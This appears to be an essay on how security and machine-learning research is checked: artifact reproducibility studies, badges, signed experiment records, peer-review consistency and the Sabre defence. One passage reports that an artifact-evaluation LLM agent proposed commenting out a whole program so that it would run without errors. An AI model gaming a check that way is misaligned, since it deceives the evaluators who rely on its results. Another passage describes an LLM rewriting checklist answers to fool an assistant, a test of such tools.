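Code can also run as expected without showing what its authors claim. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) studied 18 artifacts from papers that use LLMs or agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Ten completed their workflow as supplied, and one more did after small repairs. Chen then examined a benchmark of 102 vulnerabilities. In 30 cases where the attack program had signalled success, Chen reran it on software with the flaw fixed, and in 20 it still signalled success.

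One of these programs crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by giving it an empty value. That crash is unrelated to the flaw and also happens in the fixed version. An evaluator who tried only the vulnerable version would have seen the crash the authors described. All 30 cases come from one benchmark, so the failure rate may be different elsewhere, but the control is easy to copy, and an attack paper's artifact should include a target on which the attack ought to fail.

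### How many artifacts work

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, measured how often the artifacts of machine learning papers work. They collected 744 papers that the four security conferences published from 2013 to 2022. Each paper trained a machine learning model and reported the model's performance, so the collection includes papers that used machine learning as a tool, for example to detect malware.

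Only 298 of the papers (40%) came with code that the team could obtain. The team spent up to an hour getting each artifact to work and trained models for at most 10 hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Under these rules, 56% of the artifacts did not run, 20% reproduced the paper's results, and 4% gave different results. The rest ran but lacked files, settings or useful output. Overall, the team reproduced the results of about 8% of all 744 papers.

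More time would have fixed some of the failures, and other artifacts may have worked when they were new. The most common problem was that authors had not recorded which version of a software dependency they used, or that version was no longer available. Other artifacts were never enough to check a claim. One paper claimed a gain in performance, but its code printed only "DONE!". Another left out its data, and collecting them again required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

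### Did evaluation committees help?

Two papers give opposite accounts of what this study found about evaluation committees. Rani and Rossow (2026) write in *Beyond Reproducibility* that it shows evaluation improving success rates. Keita and Homan (2026) write in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that committees brought no statistically significant improvement in "availability or functionality".

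The original paper supports neither account fully. Olszewski and colleagues tested only availability, comparing the share of papers with code before 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee, with the share from 2020 on. They concluded that the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

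They observed that artifacts evaluated at USENIX Security worked more often than others, but had too few to test whether committees made code more likely to run. Keita and Homan are therefore right about availability but wrong about functionality, and Rani and Rossow treat an untested observation as a finding.

The availability test is also weak evidence that committees have no effect. According to the paper, USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences with a committee between 2020 and 2022, but the hypothesis covered all four. Papers from the other three, which no committee could have influenced, would have diluted any effect at USENIX.

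A follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), had enough data for a better test. It examined 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences, two of which had introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than others (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval extended from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so the data show no clear difference.

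The contrast may come from how the two venues evaluate artifacts. ACSAC's evaluators exchange comments with authors for a month, and authors can repair their artifacts in response, whereas WiSec's evaluators try the artifact and report the result. But authors whose code already works may also be more willing to submit it, and neither study could separate this effect from the committee's influence.

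Artifacts with badges can also stop working over time. The 2025 study covered 22 artifacts with a badge for reproduced results, and about a quarter did not run when the team tried them. In the 2023 study, the team followed the instructions for 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15. Most disagreements came from outdated software or data that only the committee had permission to use.

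### LLMs as evaluators

Because evaluation takes so many hours, researchers have tried to automate it. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues built a three-stage tool, described in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). First, a model estimates from a paper and the accompanying instructions whether the code is likely to run. Then an agent tries to install and run the code, and finally a model checks the paper's method for common pitfalls. They compared the results of the first two stages with those of Olszewski and colleagues.

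Together, these stages agreed with the human testers on 72% of 126 papers. A tool that rejected every artifact would have agreed slightly more often, because the testers found that 74% of the artifacts did not run without repairs. The reported percentages imply that the first stage, meant to filter out hopeless cases, rejected only six of 130 papers, and three of those had code that ran.

On its own, the agent set up about 28% of the artifacts that had worked for the human testers. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model far weaker than current ones, so this figure is weak evidence of what agents can do now. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) describes newer agents, including one that compares the tables in a paper with the artifact's output.

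A stronger agent would still need supervision. During development, Heye and colleagues' agent once proposed turning an entire program into comments, which a computer skips, so that it would run without errors. An evaluator who checked only for error messages would have accepted the program.

### Artifacts that endanger their users

People who download an artifact run a stranger's code on their own computers, and artifact evaluation does not include a security check. Rani and Rossow used two automated tools to scan 1,388 artifacts from the four security conferences, published between 2023 and 2025. The tools produced 132,431 warnings. The researchers picked five artifacts for each of the 50 most widespread kinds of warning and examined the resulting 250 warnings by hand.

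Of these, 138 were false alarms and 112 (44.8%) were relevant to security. But in 102 of the 112, the researchers found no way for an outsider to exploit the weakness as the artifact is currently used. Only 10 posed a plausible risk if somebody reused the code. The sample gives every kind of warning equal weight, so 44.8% is not an estimate for all 132,431.

One of the 10 was a tool that checks files against a specification. To save time, it stores its results in a format that can contain executable code, and it loads the stored file before verifying it. Researchers often share the files it checks as public benchmarks, so an attacker could publish a harmless-looking benchmark with a malicious stored file next to it and take over the computer of anyone who used both.

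Rani and Rossow also built an LLM agent to sort the warnings. It separated relevant warnings from false alarms with 94.4% accuracy using Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6% using the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Such a tool could help committees, but it covers only accidental flaws that the scanners detect. In their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found an artifact whose instructions did not mention that it switched off a memory protection on the user's computer and never switched it back on.

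### A signed record of the experiment

An artifact can show that code can produce a result, but not that the authors got their published numbers from that code. Keita and Homan argue that conferences should require "nonrepudiable" results, meaning that authors cannot later alter or deny the record of what their computation produced. They also present a tool, K-Veritas, but do not measure whether it reduces fraud or error.

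An author starts an experiment through K-Veritas, which records the program's output, the state of the code and the computer's activity every second. It condenses the record into a digest, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the record. An independent service signs the digest without seeing the data. In one published example, the record covers 2 hours and 23 minutes of training a small language model and contains 7,200 measurements of the computer's activity.

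The guarantee has a precise form. Let *R* be the true record, and let *R\** and *σ\** be a record and signature that a cheating author presents. Then

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Verify}(R^*,\sigma^*)=1 \ \text{and}\ R^*\neq R\right]\leq \varepsilon_{\mathrm{sig}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{hash}}$$

The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero, so an altered record will almost certainly fail the check. The formula does not cover false records that K-Veritas itself makes, for example when the author has tampered with the operating system or written a program that does heavy computing and then prints invented numbers.

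Authors can also run an experiment many times outside K-Veritas and record only a favourable run. Keita and Homan acknowledge these gaps but argue that faking results would at least require more than a text editor. They estimate that conferences could make such records compulsory within three to eight years of first adopting them. They also acknowledge that authentic numbers do not fix a badly designed experiment. The email paper's 100 fixed emails, for example, would pass this test and also earn the badges.

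### Releasing or withholding an attack

Releasing the attack in the email paper would let others check it, but would also make it available to fraudsters. Other attack papers involve the same tradeoff. Researchers also need working attacks to test their defences.

Withholding the code protects people only if attackers cannot easily rebuild it from the paper. Skilled attackers often can, so withholding it mainly stops unskilled ones. If an AI agent can turn the description into a working attack, withholding the code protects people less, but it also hinders honest readers less, because they can use an agent too. Many authors release their attacks. *NeuroStrike*, an attack on LLMs presented at NDSS 2026, received all three badges.

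Authors can release some parts of an artifact and withhold others. For the email paper, a partial release would include everything except the messages that beat the filter. Readers could rerun the original test and recompute the later result of 4 successes in 20 from the log. They could not confirm that a logged success was real, which matters because Chen found so many false signals. Publishing a cryptographic digest of the withheld messages would let anyone who obtained them later verify that nobody had replaced them.

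With access on request, authors share the complete artifact only with readers they approve. Zenodo supports this and stores the artifact permanently. In 2026, USENIX recommended this arrangement for sensitive material only. Verification then depends on the authors' cooperation, and they can refuse a critic whose check they would rather avoid. Olszewski and colleagues waited months for answers to some requests in their 2023 study, and in 2025 they found that one contact address no longer existed.

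A delayed release eventually gives readers the whole attack. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy evaluates artifacts under embargo if the authors publish them later. For ordinary software, the delay only postpones replication, since researchers can usually install the old, vulnerable version and repeat the attack. But if only the provider can run a model, the vulnerable version may be gone by the time the code is released.

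Some artifacts may have to be shared only with the reviewers or the evaluation committee. At USENIX Security 2026, authors could apply for the functional and reproduced badges even if they could not make an artifact public, and ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* also allowed private artifacts. The IEEE symposium does not evaluate artifacts that will never be public. When a result is reproduced privately, readers know that independent people obtained it, but they cannot look for errors those people missed or try the attack on a new defence.

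For the email paper, a partial release combined with private evaluation seems best. The paper claims that the filter withstands most attacks, even from someone who has a copy, so publishing the filter creates no risk outside the threat model. The messages that get past the filter are a small part of the artifact, and evaluators could confirm within minutes that they work.

### When the target has changed

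When the target is a commercial model, authors can share their own part of the experiment but not the model, and the provider may change the model before the evaluation committee can repeat the attack. In the first 2026 cycle, USENIX sent authors its decisions on 4 December 2025, and the committee's discussions with them ran from 6 February to 4 March. Evaluators who repeated an attack during those discussions would have tested whatever version the provider offered then.

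After such a change, running the attack again is a new experiment, but readers can still check the scoring if the authors saved and shared every answer. They have to trust that the model gave those answers, though a signed record from the time of the test could help. Keita and Homan extend their proposal to agents, where it guarantees only what the system logged at the time, not that a second run would match. That guarantee suits a model nobody can run again. But an author who controls the computer could send the queries to a different model and record its answers, so a signature from the provider would be stronger evidence.

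Saved answers help readers check the results of jailbreak research, but a successful answer may contain instructions that the model should have refused to give. If authors withhold the answers and the provider withdraws the model, readers can check little more than whether the code runs. Authors can partly address this by sharing the answers confidentially with the evaluation committee.

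## How reviewers and readers use these statements

Few readers of the email paper will download and run the filter. Most will judge the result from the text, and reviewers with many other submissions to read may do the same.

A statement or artifact in a paper can give readers reason to believe the paper in three ways. It can let other people check a claim, as a log of every attempt does. It can commit the authors to a claim that others could show to be false, such as "at most 4 of our 20 instructions get past the filter". Or it can only signal care, as "we considered the ethical implications of this work thoroughly" does. Careful authors may write such sentences more often than careless ones, so the sentences have some value as evidence, but nobody can show that they are false.

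| Part of the paper | Main use to a reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Check | Others can rerun the test, at least on the parts that the authors shared. |
| Data description | Check if the data are public, otherwise commitment | Readers can search public data for duplicates or wrong dates. |
| Measurements | Commitment, and sometimes check | A repeat of the experiment could contradict them, and some figures are impossible on their face. |
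| Threat model | Commitment | One successful attack within its limits refutes a defence. A vague threat model commits the authors to nothing. |
| Limitations | Commitment if they give a size or direction, otherwise signal | "Our results may not generalise" cannot turn out to be false. |
| Ethics statement | Mostly signal | Outsiders rarely see how the authors behaved, though a vendor can confirm the date of a report. |
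| Artifact badge | Evidence of somebody else's check | It covers only what the badge's criteria cover. |

### How reviewers judge papers

Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, interviewed 21 people who had served on the programme committees of leading security conferences. When asked how they evaluate papers, 19 named novelty, the only criterion that more than half of them mentioned. Nine named correctness, seven the evaluation and six the writing. The question was open-ended, so some may have left out correctness because they took it for granted.

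The reviewers named 16 criteria for judging papers and 52 "red flags" that make them more likely to reject one, including a missing attack model, unclear limitations, exaggerated claims and bad grammar. One said that low acceptance rates can tempt reviewers to look for reasons to reject papers. Authors therefore have a motive to include every expected part, even if they have little to put in it. The interviews ended in March 2020, before most of the current rules on ethics and artifacts were introduced, so reviewers may now pay more attention to both.

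The most common complaint in the interviews was that decisions on middling papers seem random. NeurIPS measured this in 2021 by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the outcome for 882 papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
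|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If they had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Withdrawn papers are treated as agreement in the 23.0% figure, and excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

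*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which reanalyses a similar experiment from 2014, attributes the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective judgements. Two reviewers can agree that a result is correct but disagree about whether it is interesting, so these figures do not mean that half of the accepted papers were wrong. Still, acceptance or rejection alone is weak evidence about a paper's quality.

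The committees agreed even less about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. At the security conferences, too, whether an ethics committee sees a paper may depend heavily on who reviews it.

### Checking the checklist

NeurIPS introduced its author checklist in the year of that experiment. The two committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have by chance, compared with 31% less often in 2014, so reviewing did not become clearly more consistent. The comparison can't isolate the checklist's effect, because submissions also increased more than fivefold over the same period.

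In the 2024 version of the checklist, authors answered 15 questions, for example on whether they report error bars, and justified each answer in a few words. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant based on GPT-4 that authors could use to compare these answers with their paper. Authors used it for 234 submissions, and only they saw its feedback. About 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards found it useful, but 20 of the 52 responses that described problems mentioned inaccuracy. In one case, the assistant mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

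The assistant marked at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, so its warnings did little to distinguish careful papers from careless ones. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some authors may have added useful details, but longer justifications do not show that the research improved.

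Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had a second LLM use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications in three rounds, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant accepted some new justifications that described hardware not mentioned in the paper or gave a placeholder address as the link to the code.

The assistant did not open links, so a tool that opens them could catch the placeholder. Invented hardware is harder to catch if the authors never state what they used. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but it would still need something other than the authors' text to check their answers against.

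### The Sabre defence

Sabre is a defence against adversarial examples that filters each input before the classifier processes it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper describing it for 2024. The paper included a threat model, comparisons with other defences, tests with five standard attacks, and public code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of that code, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

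Readers could see from the reported results alone that something was wrong. The paper reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by half of the full brightness range, which is enough to turn every image plain grey. In a test on spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step attack, which suggests that the attack was not working. A checklist that Carlini and others published in 2019 warns about impossible accuracy like that in the first result. When Carlini gave GPT-4 this checklist and a picture of the relevant results, it identified both problems, but he had told it where to look, so this doesn't show that it would have found them in the full paper.

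The cause was in the evaluation code. The paper stated repeatedly that Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, which the attacks needed, but the code applied a technique meant for filters without one. This replaced the true gradient with a much less useful estimate. After Carlini removed the technique, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and it fell to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of seven. The statement about the gradient had probably reassured reviewers, but comparing it with the code also showed which line was unnecessary.

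Other statements were falsely reassuring. The paper described Sabre as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks", but its developers had not designed an attack against Sabre. They explained to Carlini that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. A reader who knew the usual meaning would have believed that Sabre had passed a test that nobody had carried out. The five attacks listed were also a weaker test than they appeared, because several were nearly identical and all relied on the same faulty gradient.

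Carlini prints the developers' reply in full. The developers attribute the higher accuracy under attack to their filter, which removes more noise when there is more to remove. They accept the argument about grey images in theory, but object that no attack is guaranteed to find such changes. That objection does not justify the 93% figure, because an attacker can turn an image grey without any search.

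The developers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them. They first said the original release had accidentally left out a necessary rounding step. Later they removed this step and said the new version matched the experiments in the paper. Under the reference attack, that version scored 100% on a set of images for which the paper had reported 93%. The public code made it possible to find the error, but not to establish which program produced the published numbers. A signed record of the kind Keita and Homan propose could have identified that program.

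### Badges and citations

Citation counts may help show whether artifact badges make readers trust a paper more. *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* (Frachtenberg, 2022) compares citations for 2,439 papers from 56 conferences in 2017. Papers that shared artifacts had about 34% more citations than others after adjustment for factors such as the conference and the number of co-authors. But papers with an "evaluated" badge had fewer citations than other papers with artifacts. This comparison was not adjusted, so it may reflect which conferences awarded badges. None of the six conferences that evaluated artifacts was a security conference.

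Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022), in *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations*, found no general gain in citations from either artifacts or badges among 3,650 papers on software engineering and programming languages. They tested each conference and year separately, so each test included few papers and could easily miss a moderate effect.

The team did find that badges are associated with the property they certify. Among papers for which they found an artifact link, 0.4% of those with an "available" badge had no working link, compared with 9.7% of those without the badge. The badge requires archiving, which probably explains much of the difference, although papers with the badge were also newer.

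Even a clear correlation between badges and citations would not show that badges cause trust. A team with more time may produce both a more influential paper and a better artifact. Researchers may cite a paper because they use its software, whether or not it has a badge. They also cite work they don't trust. For example, the Sabre paper used an earlier defence, ME-Net, for comparison, although Sabre's developers knew that other researchers had broken it. A direct test would be to show people the same paper with and without a badge and ask how much they trust its results.

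Badges could also harm papers that lack them. According to the *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (2023), researchers at a workshop on operating systems feared that readers would dismiss papers without all three badges, and that students would avoid projects that could not earn them. A project may be unable to earn a badge because it uses company data that is confidential for good reasons. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that a badge is less informative than a statement of which forms of openness the authors achieved and why they could not achieve the others.

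### When fluent text is cheap

USENIX allows authors to use AI tools to prepare papers for its 2027 symposium. By submitting, they confirm that they have reviewed all AI-generated text, code, data and references as if they had written them themselves. If a paper contains references to works that don't exist, wrong author names, invented claims or falsified results, USENIX treats this as academic misconduct and may reject the paper without full review.

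Anyone can check in a minute or two whether a reference exists, but reviewers often don't. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%. It also notes that reviewers gave some ICLR 2026 submissions with invented references 8 out of 10. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. None of these is a security conference, so rates at security conferences may differ. An invented reference shows that the authors did not check everything they submitted, though not that an experiment is wrong.

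USENIX also limits each author to seven papers per review cycle. Doupé quotes its 2025 chairs as saying that six people each co-authored at least 20 submissions, and that one of the six co-authored 39. One person probably couldn't check every line of 39 papers.

The rules on responsibility matter more as polished statements become weaker evidence of careful work. In an invented example, half of all papers come from careful teams, and 80% of careful teams but only 20% of careless ones write a thoughtful ethics statement. A reader who finds such a statement can be 80% confident that the team was careful. If AI tools raise these shares to 95% and 90%, the reader's confidence falls to 51%, barely more than without the statement. The same effect occurs whenever the tools help careless teams more than careful ones. The tools also benefit people who write English poorly, because reviewers who treat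 bad grammar as a red flag will reject fewer of their sound papers.

Precise commitments remain more useful because readers can test them even if an LLM wrote them. Anyone with the filter and the instructions can check the claim that "at most 4 of our 20 instructions get past the filter". A log of attempts is weaker evidence because an LLM can invent a plausible one. For the email paper, reviewers should therefore give more weight to a filter they can run than to a log they can only read. AI agents could reduce the work of checking by looking up every reference, rerunning the 100 emails and trying new wordings, but a person would still have to decide whether those tests match the paper's threat model.
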